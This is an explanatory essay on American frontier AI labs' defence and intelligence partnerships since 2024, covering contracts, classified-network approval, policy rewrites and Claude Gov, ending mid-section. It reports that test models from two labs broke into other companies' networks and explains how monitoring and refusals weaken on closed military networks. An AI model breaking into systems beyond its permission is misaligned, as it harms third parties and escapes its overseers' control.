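# Frontier AI Labs' National-Security Partnerships Since 2024 as Partial Nationalization

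## Partial nationalization and classified AI work: the terms explained

Since 2024 the companies behind the most capable American AI models have become suppliers to the US military and intelligence services. The Defense Department, which the government has also called the Department of War since September 2025, signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to put their models on classified networks, the closed government computer systems that hold secret material. Anthropic's model, Claude, was already in use there. For their commercial products, these companies train models to refuse certain requests, and they also monitor for misuse and ban some uses. Secret government work raises the question of what happens to these safety practices when most of the people who made a model can't see how it is used. It also raises the question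 of how private a company is if the government decides how its model may be used and who may know about it.

### Control without ownership

Nationalization traditionally means a state taking ownership of private assets. The essay *Soft Nationalization* starts from that definition and argues that a government takeover of AI development is unlikely in the United States. It predicts that officials will instead use one policy lever after another as national security seems to require. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* uses "soft" nationalization differently, to mean equity stakes or wealth-sharing partnerships, which could give the state a share of the profits but little say over the product. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written after the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, warns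 that the term can obscure as much as it clarifies.

When applied to the labs' defence arrangements, "partial nationalization" means that the state controls some of what a private company does without owning the company. That control can be over the use of the company's product, its staff, its information or its direction. A government can get such control in at least five ways.

The mildest form of control is to direct the company's work by contract. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave each of the four companies an award with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) made public the paperwork, which committed them to build prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They also agreed to brief the department on how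 their models perform and where the technology is heading. Any customer who commissions work has some influence over the supplier, so a contract alone barely counts as control.

The state can also decide how the product is used. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Such a clause lets the department use the product for any legal purpose, including those the company's own rules forbid.

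Security clearances give the government some control over people and information. At the Secret level, for example, only US citizens may work on the systems that carry the data, so a lab cannot send its best-qualified engineer if that engineer is not a US citizen. An employee with a clearance cannot share what they learn with colleagues who lack one.

Compelling supply is a much stronger step. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders for national defence. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth warned Anthropic that the department might use the act to make the company provide Claude without its restrictions.

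The last lever is to exclude a supplier from the market. A statute known as Section 3252 lets the defense secretary bar a supplier from national security systems as a "supply chain risk", which Congress defined as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert such a system. Hegseth applied it to Anthropic in March 2026. The district court set that decision aside in August. A second designation, under a different law, went to another court.

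These levers differ in how freely a company can refuse. A company that turns down a contract or a clearance loses only the business, whereas compulsion removes the option to refuse and exclusion penalizes refusal. The levers can also be combined. At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" or face compulsion or exclusion. A clause that looks voluntary on paper may be less voluntary when the alternative is a blacklist. However, the district court noted that nobody disputes the department's freedom to choose its AI vendor. It is also normal for a buyer to drop a supplier over unwelcome terms. Much of the dispute over the word "nationalization" is about where hard bargaining ends and control begins.

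### How a model reaches a classified network

A company needs a facility clearance before it can do classified work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vets the company for this clearance and vets its employees separately. Anthropic's vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months.

The computer service needs its own approval. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets security rules for the department's cloud suppliers. Its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) sorts information into "Impact Levels", and the level determines which of the provider's staff may have access.

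| Impact Level | Information | Provider staff with access |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public or low-sensitivity unclassified data | No restriction by nationality |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, including some mission data | US citizens, nationals and "US persons" (chiefly permanent residents) |
| 5 | More sensitive controlled information; unclassified national security systems | As for Level 4 |
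| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | US citizens only |

Approval takes two steps. First, DISA assesses a particular service sponsored by a part of the department and grants it a provisional authorization. Then the office that wants to use the service accepts the risk for its own data and issues an authority to operate. The provisional authorization covers one service, not the company, so an AI application that runs on another firm's approved cloud still needs its own. The department can revoke the authorization, and it expects six months' notice before a provider changes hands, which is unusual for a customer.

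Level 6 has much stricter requirements than Levels 4 and 5. The provider must run the service on infrastructure separate from everything else it operates, and users connect through SIPRNet (the military's Secret network) or other approved circuits. The provider must have a facility clearance and cleared staff, including top management, or show that it can get them. At least five employees must have passed the most thorough background investigation so that they can attend higher-level meetings with the government. Yet DISA expects the infrastructure to be an exact or close copy of the commercial one. The guide does not cover anything above Secret, for which the intelligence agencies offer their own approved clouds.

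AI labs mostly do not build these clouds. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes one, Azure Government Secret, which connects directly to SIPRNet and is operated by cleared US citizens. The lab supplies a model, and the cloud company and the Defense Department test it before anyone uses it in operations. Often another firm works between the lab and the military. Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, runs the Maven Smart System, which the military uses for targeting and other tasks, and Claude worked inside Maven until the Pentagon replaced it. In that arrangement, the lab's terms of use apply to the military through the contractor's agreement, so the lab may have no direct contract with the people using its model.

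News that "the Pentagon uses" a model therefore doesn't establish whether the work is classified or what security level applies. Vincent (2026) explains in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department runs commercial models both on classified systems and on GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work, with different suppliers and security levels. Claude's June 2025 authorization for Levels 4 and 5, for instance, covered only unclassified work.

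### Other transaction agreements

The four awards of July 2025 were prototype "other transaction agreements", The Decoder reported. These are binding contracts that are not subject to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary federal purchases. Congress first allowed them in 1989 for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and later extended them to the whole department and to prototypes and production. They are attractive because the two sides can start from a "blank sheet of paper" and write whatever terms suit the project, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office. If the department chose the prototype's maker in a competition, it can then give that company the production work without a second competition.

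The department's spending through these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024, and in March 2025 Hegseth made them the default for software acquisition. GAO accepts that the agreements may draw in companies that would otherwise avoid defence work, but found a risk of reduced accountability and transparency. *Defense Primer* (Carpenter and Neenan, 2024), a briefing for Congress, traces this risk to the exemptions that make the agreements flexible, because they also remove rules meant to promote openness and competition.

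Because there are no standard terms, finding out what OpenAI or Google agreed to about surveillance or weapons requires reading the agreements themselves, not just the regulations.

Public records of the spending are also incomplete. Arkin (2026), in *Federal Information Transparency*, testified for the audit office that $77.5 billion in Defense Department agreements from fiscal 2021 to 2025 appeared in one federal database, SAM.gov, but not in USAspending.gov, the official public source on federal spending. The disclosure law neither lists these agreements nor excludes them. The Treasury thinks agencies should not report them on USAspending.gov, while the White House budget office tells agencies to decide by the type of funding. The journalist Jack Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, found that readers now need a government login to see such records in SAM.gov.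 He also found that the department had committed only $2 million under OpenAI's "$200 million" agreement by the spring of 2026. The larger figure is the most the department may spend, so it is a poor guide to the size of the deal. Even a complete database entry would omit the clauses on use, which matter most for safety, because entries give only amounts, dates and a line of description.

### Three layers of protection

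The district court described three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude, and these layers are also useful for thinking about other companies' models. Each depends on different conditions, and classified work affects some more than others.

The first layer is training, in which developers shape a model so that it tends to follow human intentions and refuses some requests. When The Intercept asked the consumer version of ChatGPT to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, the model refused. Because this layer is part of the model, it carries over to a classified network and works even if nobody at the company sees the prompts. But the customer has to receive the version with that training, not a more compliant one. Anthropic also needs to learn of failures, because it cannot patch a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a replacement. Trained refusals are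 also imprecise. In 2025 the commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic and its partners arranged access that suited the agency's work. Problems like this are a legitimate reason to build government-specific models, apart from any wish to loosen the rules.

The second layer consists of safeguards that operate while the model is in use. A classifier, usually a smaller model, scores requests and answers for signs of harm and in some cases blocks them, which requires access to the traffic and the ability to stop it. Patterns that emerge only over weeks also require a person at the company who can review flagged conversations and cut off the user. A lab has all of this on its own servers, but on a customer's closed network it has only what the customer grants. Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national-security users, kept a monitor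 that recorded risk scores, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

The last term is the usage policy, a list of things that customers promise not to do. Enforcing it requires a way to detect violations and a remedy, such as suspending the account. Anthropic had no technical means of doing either with the military. The district court called the policy "a purely contractual limit". The company could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. According to The Intercept, Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he did not know.

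Such a policy may still have some value. The department spent months trying to get two of Anthropic's restrictions removed, which suggests it expected them to have some effect. But officials also objected on principle to any supplier holding a veto, so the dispute is not clear proof that the restrictions were changing what the military did.

### Evidence on secret arrangements

Released contracts are the best evidence of what the parties agreed to, but few are available. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. Many of those pages are heavily redacted, and by September 2026 only one released contract, OpenAI's, covered work on classified networks. Contracts also cannot show how the military later used the models.

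Sometimes it is unclear whether a document is the actual contract. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) concerns a document that describes OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". The government's lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and some days later called it a non-final version. OpenAI says it rejected the phrase. Neither side has produced the final text. The document is good evidence that someone at the Pentagon wanted such models, but it does little to show that OpenAI agreed to supply them.

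Court records are more reliable, because each side has a reason to attack the other's account. Many of the facts in the district court's order come from statements by Anthropic's side, and "undisputed" means only that the government did not contest them. But the government had strong reason to contest them, since its original case for the blacklisting relied on the claim that Anthropic could access its models after delivery. It backed away from that claim in court, so the finding that Anthropic has no such access is about as well established as anything known about these systems.

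Statements by companies and officials show what position each has taken publicly, which matters when they later depart from it. They are much weaker evidence of what is in a contract that outsiders cannot read. For example, OpenAI's spokesperson told The Intercept that its signed agreement bars mass domestic surveillance, but the company did not release the full agreement.

Press reports based on unnamed sources are often the earliest account of a negotiation and can go out of date within days. On March 3, 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed to add surveillance protections to their new contract, though neither had formally signed the new language. The article is evidence of where the talks stood that day, but the signed text could still have differed.

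## From bans on military use to the July 2025 Defense Department contracts

At the start of 2024, OpenAI's published rules prohibited "military and warfare" uses of its models, and Google had a pledge not to build AI for weapons. By mid-July 2025, both companies, along with Anthropic and xAI, had agreed to build prototypes for the Defense Department. The policy changes in between differed in kind, and some left a company with much more say over a military customer than others did.

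### OpenAI narrows its ban to weapons

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". OpenAI dropped the phrase "military and warfare" from the rewritten policy, which prohibited users from "us[ing] our service to harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported the change two days later, and The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* included a screenshot of the new text.

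The changelog at the end of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) confirms the date. In the entry for that day, OpenAI describes the new version as "clearer" and more "service-specific", but the entry does not mention that a ban on military work had ended.

The company's spokesperson, Niko Felix, also said at first that the rewrite was for clarity. In a second email to The Intercept, Felix added that OpenAI wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA. Felix said the bans on developing or using weapons, injuring people, and destroying property still applied to everyone, including the military, but would not say whether the general rule against harm covered all military use.

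OpenAI had moved from banning military use in general to banning particular acts, such as developing weapons. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, pointed out that this left room to support military operations as long as the work did not directly involve developing weapons. She thought the distinction disingenuous, because a weapon depends on the command and control systems around it. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security firm Trail of Bits, said the new policy emphasized legality over safety, and noted that much weapons development and warfare is lawful. Her concern proved relevant two years later, when the Defense Department demanded "any lawful use". However, the January 2024 policy still banned weapons work even when it was lawful, so OpenAI was not yet simply deferring to the law.

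The old ban may have had little practical effect. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and some military personnel already seemed to be using customised versions of ChatGPT for paperwork. Still, on a plain reading the ban ruled out an official contract with the Pentagon, and the new wording removed that barrier.

OpenAI's policy that took effect on November 20, 2026 still prohibits "weapons development, procurement, or use". It also prohibits national-security and intelligence work that the company has not reviewed and approved. But OpenAI may exempt chosen partners from some restrictions case by case, so the public list of prohibitions does not fully show what an approved government customer may do.

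### Anthropic's exceptions by contract

Anthropic had adopted a similar arrangement in 2024. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), effective June 6, contained no general ban on military use, but it prohibited users from producing or designing weapons. It also prohibited tracking people without their consent, listing "battlefield management applications", facial recognition and predictive policing as examples. However, Anthropic reserved the right to agree to different limits with "certain governmental customers" if it judged the contract's restrictions and safeguards adequate.

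Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, an undated announcement from around the same time, said that selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Permitted uses included combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of possible military action so that diplomats had time to prevent it. Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. A help page, *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, also lists domestic surveillance as still banned. Anthropic and the Defense Department fell out over surveillance and autonomous weapons in 2026.

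The help page also lists what Anthropic considers when choosing agencies: their legal powers, the safeguards against misuse and mistakes, how much independent and democratic oversight they are under, and how willing they are to keep talking to Anthropic. Suppliers don't usually ask an intelligence service for continuing dialogue. At first the exceptions covered only models at "AI Safety Level 2" on Anthropic's scale of how dangerous a model could be and what protection it needs. Anthropic presented this limit as provisional and did not announce in advance what terms would apply to more capable models.

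This approach left more of the decision with the company than OpenAI's rewrite did, because the default stayed strict and an agency had to qualify for anything looser. Its disadvantage is that the real terms are in contracts that outsiders can't read. Anthropic could relax a restriction for one agency without changing its public policy, so that policy is only weak evidence of what the agency may do.

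### Meta opens Llama and Google drops two pledges

In November 2024 Meta made its Llama models available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to their contractors. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024), the announcement by Meta's president of global affairs, named Anduril, Lockheed Martin and Palantir among the partners. Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could make repairs faster. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* reports that Scale AI, a data company, was adapting Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities, in a version called Defense Llama.

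Clegg said the countries using the models had a responsibility to deploy AI ethically and in line with international law, but he did not list any uses that would stay off limits to these customers. He justified the change by arguing that China and other competitors were building their own open models, and that American ones should become the world's standard.

Anyone can download Llama's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which isn't true of Claude or ChatGPT. This difference matters more than the wording, because a contractor can retrain Llama and run it in a data centre that Meta can't monitor, and Meta can't cut anyone off. In September 2025 Meta extended the offer to American allies. Its announcement, *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025), also described the wearable devices the company was developing with Anduril for soldiers.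 Meta was not among the four companies that signed agreements with the Pentagon's AI office that summer.

Google's restrictions were older, dating from 2018. That year, thousands of its employees petitioned the company to leave Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used Google's AI to analyse drone footage, and dozens resigned, as Kelleher reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). In June, Google published AI principles that listed four kinds of application it would not pursue. It replaced them in February 2025, in Google's *Responsible AI*, with a shorter text that has no such list, though two of the four pledges survive in a softer form.

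| What Google pledged in 2018 not to pursue | Google's position from February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | Google assesses whether benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks" |
| Weapons, and other technologies mainly meant to injure people | No equivalent |
| Surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | No equivalent |
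| Technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Google says its work will "stay consistent with" widely accepted principles of both |

The 2025 principles weaken the limits on weapons more than those on surveillance. A surveillance project that violated human rights would still conflict with the principles, but most weapons are legal, so the principles don't specifically rule them out.

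But even the 2018 pledges allowed Google to do plenty of military work. It said at the time that it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The weapons pledge covered only technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help to do so. A general-purpose model that helps an analyst read intelligence reports would probably have been allowed. The change replaced a fixed rule that employees could hold Google to with Google's own weighing of costs and benefits. As its reasons, Google cited global competition for AI leadership and the need for companies and democratic governments to work together on AI that "supports national security". The Pentagon contract came five months after the change, but the timing alone doesn't establish that Google changed its principles to win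 it.

### The first partnerships

Before the labs had large contracts of their own, their models were reaching national-security users mostly through other companies. In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon arranged to offer Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies on Palantir's platform, hosted in Amazon's cloud. According to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, the planned uses were reviewing documents, searching large datasets for patterns and helping officials make decisions. In December 2024 OpenAI partnered with Anduril, which makes drones and other weapons, to work on defences against drones. This was close to the kind of work Suchman had said the new policy would allow. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons.

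*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) claimed that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company on classified networks, the first at the National Laboratories and the first to build custom models for national-security customers. Amodei was writing during a dispute in which it helped Anthropic to look like a committed supplier. OpenAI's models had taken a similar indirect route through Microsoft, which by June 2025 had approval to offer them on its Azure cloud at the highest classification level, as Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) noted.

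### The awards of June and July 2025

On July 14, 2025, CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, announced agreements with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI's had begun on June 16, according to the contract database HigherGov, and the next day a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop, a news site on military technology, that more such partnerships were on the way. The other three were awarded on July 14. The Department of Defense's official list of that day's awards, *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), names "AIQ Phase LLC", of San Francisco, in place of xAI. AIQ Phase's agreement number directly follows those for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so it is almost certainly the entity through which xAI signed.

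The four notices are nearly identical. Each lists $1,999,998 committed at the time of award, for a total of just under $8 million against a combined ceiling of $800 million. The length of the agreements is not entirely clear. The notices give an estimated completion date of July 2026, about a year after the awards, but Anthropic announced a two-year agreement. In OpenAI's HigherGov entry, the end date moved from June 2026 to June 2027.

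Two million dollars is very little to a company that trains frontier models, so the initial money probably didn't give the department much leverage, though the prospect of larger orders may have. CDAO said the purpose was for the department to gain experience with the best commercial models and for the companies to better understand national-security needs. The office especially wanted to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a multi-step task instead of answering a single question.

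OpenAI described its Defense Department agreement as a way to improve how service members and their families get healthcare, simplify how staff look at program and purchasing data, and support "proactive cyber defense". It added that every use had to be consistent with its usage policies. The official notice describes the agreement's purpose as developing prototypes for national-security challenges in "both warfighting and enterprise domains". The two descriptions are compatible, since "enterprise" covers administrative work, but a reader of OpenAI's version would not have guessed that the agreement also covered warfighting.

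Besides its models, Google offered the department its AI chips, its data centres and an "air-gapped" cloud, one with no connection to outside networks, that was already authorized for Secret and Top Secret work (Kelly 2025, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*). Anthropic said it would build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning models trained further on the department's own material. xAI used the occasion to launch a product line called Grok for Government. Its chatbot had recently produced a stream of antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler" (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Albon noted that the Pentagon had not specified which missions the program would support.

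### What the companies agreed to deliver

The contract paperwork is much more specific than any of these announcements. The Intercept obtained it in a lawsuit with the help of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an organisation that wants the public to know how the military uses AI and under what limits. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, so it is not neutral, but the most important parts of its account are quoted from the contracts.

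Under the agreements, the companies were to give the department access to their best language models and also work with it on the "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for problems in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". In iterative refinement, users try a model on real tasks and report where it falls short, the developer improves it, and the cycle repeats. The developer therefore needs to know something about the tasks.

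For this reason all four agreements have a two-way "information sharing" provision. The department could give the companies test data for its own uses of AI, briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would comment on the department's AI strategy, present case studies and project how quickly the technology would mature. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries", and in that respect a commercial supplier was acting as a source of intelligence. The briefings would be held in both classified and unclassified settings.

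The companies would also give presentations at technical meetings, and Google would lead seminars on "responsible AI". Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would join Pentagon staff in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis and decide what they would do at each step.

Under the information-sharing provision, briefings on missions and threats were meant "to inform development / release of technologies". A company that hears in a classified meeting what the military fears may well build different things or release them at a different time, and most of its employees could not learn why. That would give the department some influence over the company's direction. But the published wording only lets the department try to persuade a company, and gives it no power to order one to build a model or hold one back.

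Firms that sell AI were also advising the Pentagon on how to adopt it. This would be an unusual form of nationalization, and one could just as easily describe it as the industry shaping the state.

Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies AI in armed conflict, told The Intercept that the documents show engineers working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. She argued that the companies' later talk of firm red lines on autonomous weapons looks hollow because they had already signed contracts to build "autonomous systems" for the military. The quoted text supports only part of this. "Autonomous systems" can mean armed drones, but it can also mean unarmed drones or software agents that process logistics data, and the phrase appears in a list of areas rather than as a product description. Her point about integration is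 better supported, because the companies agreed to mission briefings and joint exercises, which few people would have guessed from the announcements.

OpenAI could hardly have signed such an agreement under its pre-2024 policy, because the work was explicitly military. It is less clear whether Google could have signed one under its 2018 principles. Those principles would have allowed seminars, briefings and cybersecurity tools, and might have allowed refining a model for autonomous systems, depending on what the systems did. Google still says it considers whether a project needs custom development or relies on widely available technology, and repeated refinement for military tasks is closer to custom development.

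### Redactions and later amendments

Despite the redactions, the original agreements mostly show the general purposes and kinds of cooperation. As the work progressed, the parties signed new versions that added items to the list of what the Pentagon was buying. The government withheld the descriptions of those items, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, so readers can tell that the scope widened but not by how much or in what direction.

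This makes it harder to judge the safety terms. A new deliverable could be a harmless reporting tool or a model with fewer refusals. A draft of one OpenAI amendment shows that the Pentagon asked for fewer refusals. A further amendment, in February 2026, extended OpenAI's work to classified networks. Anthropic's relationship with the department broke down in negotiations over an equivalent step.

Companies can reasonably keep some technical details from competitors, and the military can reasonably hide its plans for a new tool, but neither reason for secrecy obviously applies to the conditions of use. OpenAI has publicly described its own restrictions, which suggests that a company can disclose at least that much without revealing secrets.

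### Who should judge the risks

The companies also agreed to run "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they would predict what could go wrong with their own future products. According to the contracts, frontier labs have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and a clear view of the next wave of technology, and can therefore help the department "avoid strategic surprise". This argument has some merit, because a lab sees what a new model can do before outsiders do and has some idea of what the next one will be capable of. If the department relied entirely on outsiders, it might not learn about a dangerous capability until its adversaries did.

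Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who had criticised the company's policy change in 2024, rejects the arrangement. She is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and that it is a "subversion of democratic processes" when they take over decisions "with life-or-death consequences". In her view, the labs' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and favoured risks that suit the labs, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. She would rather the public relied on independent assessment.

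Khlaaf argued that the labs are poorly placed to design guardrails, citing disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. The break-ins show that the companies did not fully control their models, but the public knows about them because the companies reported them, so the example is less one-sided than she suggests. Her argument about incentives does not depend on it. A supplier hoping for bigger orders has a reason to emphasize dangers that call for buying more AI, such as a rival's progress, and to play down dangers that would delay a sale.

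However, in the text The Intercept has quoted, the companies forecast risks for the department but are not given authority to decide whether a model is fit for use. Khlaaf's objection is much stronger if the department does no serious testing of its own, because the supplier's account would then be the only one available.

Some signs of that appeared in 2025. For DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Brandi Vincent asked the Pentagon's AI office what it had done to check the four companies' models before making the awards. An official replied that the department would assess "both the opportunities and risks" during the prototyping and was "exercising risk management practices", but declined to elaborate. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that proper testing usually takes far longer than these awards had taken. She also noted that the department had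 recently cut its operational testing office in half, although independent assessment had long been a core requirement for military systems.

She accepted that some experimental projects don't need such tests, but thought these did because the department had announced them as a response to critical national-security challenges. She also argued that experiments carry their own risks. If a company trains a model on military data, someone without permission to see the data may be able to extract it from the model's answers. This risk applies to Anthropic's plan to fine-tune prototypes on the department's data. She also raised the Grok incident, which she attributed to xAI's own change to the chatbot's standing instructions. She thought it showed that a company can push a model towards a particular view whenever it likes, which gives AI companies "far too much control over our military systems".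 Critics of nationalization worry instead that the government will have too much control over AI companies.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, took a more moderate line. He was happy for the department to experiment, and saw the official's answer mainly as a missed chance to say that it would work with the companies on testing. But before anyone used the models in operations, he wanted the government to have the companies' internal test results and be able to run its own tests. This seems the better arrangement, because it keeps the early warning that the contracts were meant to provide without requiring the department to take a supplier's word.

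How well the government can test the models depends partly on what the companies have given it. Shanahan said it would be "a big deal" if they had handed over their model weights, because the government could then do much more than just use the models. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond to DefenseScoop's questions about the partnerships.

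## Claude Gov: a model version for national-security users

The Defense Department was already using Claude Gov, a version of Claude that Anthropic built for national-security agencies, months before the July 2025 contract. Anthropic does not share its weights, but a cloud company can host a model and pass it the military's prompts without giving the military the weights. Anthropic's lawsuit over its blacklisting has made much of the arrangement public.

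The undisputed facts in the August 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California are the best source on the safeguards. Much of the technical evidence came from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, but the government relied on his description of the testing in its own briefs.

### What Claude Gov is and who uses it

Anthropic announced the models in June 2025 in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). Agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" already had them by then, and only people working in classified environments could access them. An unnamed source in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) said the models could run in Top Secret settings. The district court found that the Defense Department had been using Claude Gov since March 2025, and defence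 and intelligence agencies had been using some version of Claude since 2024.

The department reached Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. When Anthropic announced its $200 million Pentagon agreement, it named Palantir as a partner that had built Claude into "mission workflows on classified networks". Amazon was the cloud host in the partnership of November 2024. Military users therefore had Claude before the $200 million agreement, the contract that drew the most attention. *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened Anthropic's lawsuit, describes that agreement as the company's first direct one with the Pentagon's AI office, under which Anthropic would work out possible uses and eventually design a prototype.

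It is less clear how far Claude Gov spread outside national security. According to the district court, Anthropic made an agreement in August 2025 with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to deliver Claude Gov to all three branches. That would include Congress and the courts, whose staff mostly don't work in classified environments. Either Anthropic widened access or the name covers more than one product. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, used something called "Claude for Government".

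Anthropic describes Claude Gov as a "custom fine-tuned version" of Claude and listed four improvements in its 2025 announcement. The models "refuse less" when dealing with classified information, understand intelligence and defence documents better, are more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interpret cybersecurity data better. The last three are ordinary gains in skill. The lower refusal rate changes a safeguard, although there is a sensible reason for it. A cautious model might reasonably decline to work on a document marked Secret on an ordinary computer, where it is probably a leak, but such documents are routine on a classified network.

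In its 2026 court complaint, Anthropic described the change more broadly. It said Claude Gov was less likely to refuse requests that the company would prohibit for civilians, and its examples included "military operations" and threat analysis as well as classified documents. Anthropic had reason to change its emphasis, since it wanted to reassure the public in 2025 and to show a judge in 2026 how far it had gone to accommodate the military. The broader description is probably more accurate, because a model that handled secret documents but refused to discuss operations would be of little use to a military planner.

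Anthropic also said that Claude Gov underwent "the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models, but the announcement gave no results. Models that undergo the same tests can still behave differently, and a model trained to refuse less should score differently on any test that measures refusals.

### One request through both models

Suppose an analyst has a secret report on a foreign military's computer network. The analyst asks Claude to list the network's weak points and write code to exploit one of them. (No analyst could lawfully paste the report into the commercial product, but the comparison is still useful.)

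Commercial Claude's training would probably lead it to refuse the request to write code for attacking a specific target, and it might also object to the classified material. If it complied anyway, Anthropic's real-time safeguards could detect the activity and in some cases intervene. The request would also violate the usage policy, which prohibits exploiting cyber vulnerabilities. Anthropic could review the flagged conversation and suspend the account.

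Claude Gov is more likely to help, because Anthropic trained it for this kind of user. The monitor gives the prompt a risk score and records it, but cannot block the answer, and Anthropic cannot read the score. By January 2026, the Defense Department's version of the usage policy also allowed offensive cyber operations. If the analyst is acting under proper orders, the product is working as intended.

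| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on military systems |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Refuses many requests that Anthropic considers harmful | Refuses less, including on classified documents and military operations |
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervenes | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see; cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Bans exploiting vulnerabilities, designing weapons and surveillance without consent, among other things | Allows foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection; bans mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |
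| Enforcement by Anthropic | Can review flagged use and suspend accounts | Has only its contractual rights |

The harder case is a request that the policy still prohibits. Suppose the analyst asks Claude Gov to combine commercial records of people's movements and web browsing into profiles of thousands of Americans. Amodei gave this kind of surveillance as an example of something Anthropic would not allow even though the law may, since the government can buy such records without a warrant. The monitor might give the request a high score, but that would not block the request or alert Anthropic, so only the model's own training could prevent the misuse at that moment.

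It is uncertain whether the training would work. The district court found only that "some" of the commercial model's protections also exist on Claude Gov, and did not specify which requests Claude Gov refuses. Even a well-trained refusal would be a weak defence against mass surveillance, because an analyst or an automated system could send the records one person at a time, and each request might look like routine intelligence work. Someone would have to look at thousands of prompts together to recognise the mass surveillance, and Anthropic cannot look at any of them.

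An inspector general or a commander with access to the monitor's scores could still use them to look for abuse by the department's own staff. The court's findings don't cover who can read the scores or whether anyone does, so it is impossible to judge how much protection this provides.

### Looser terms with two bans

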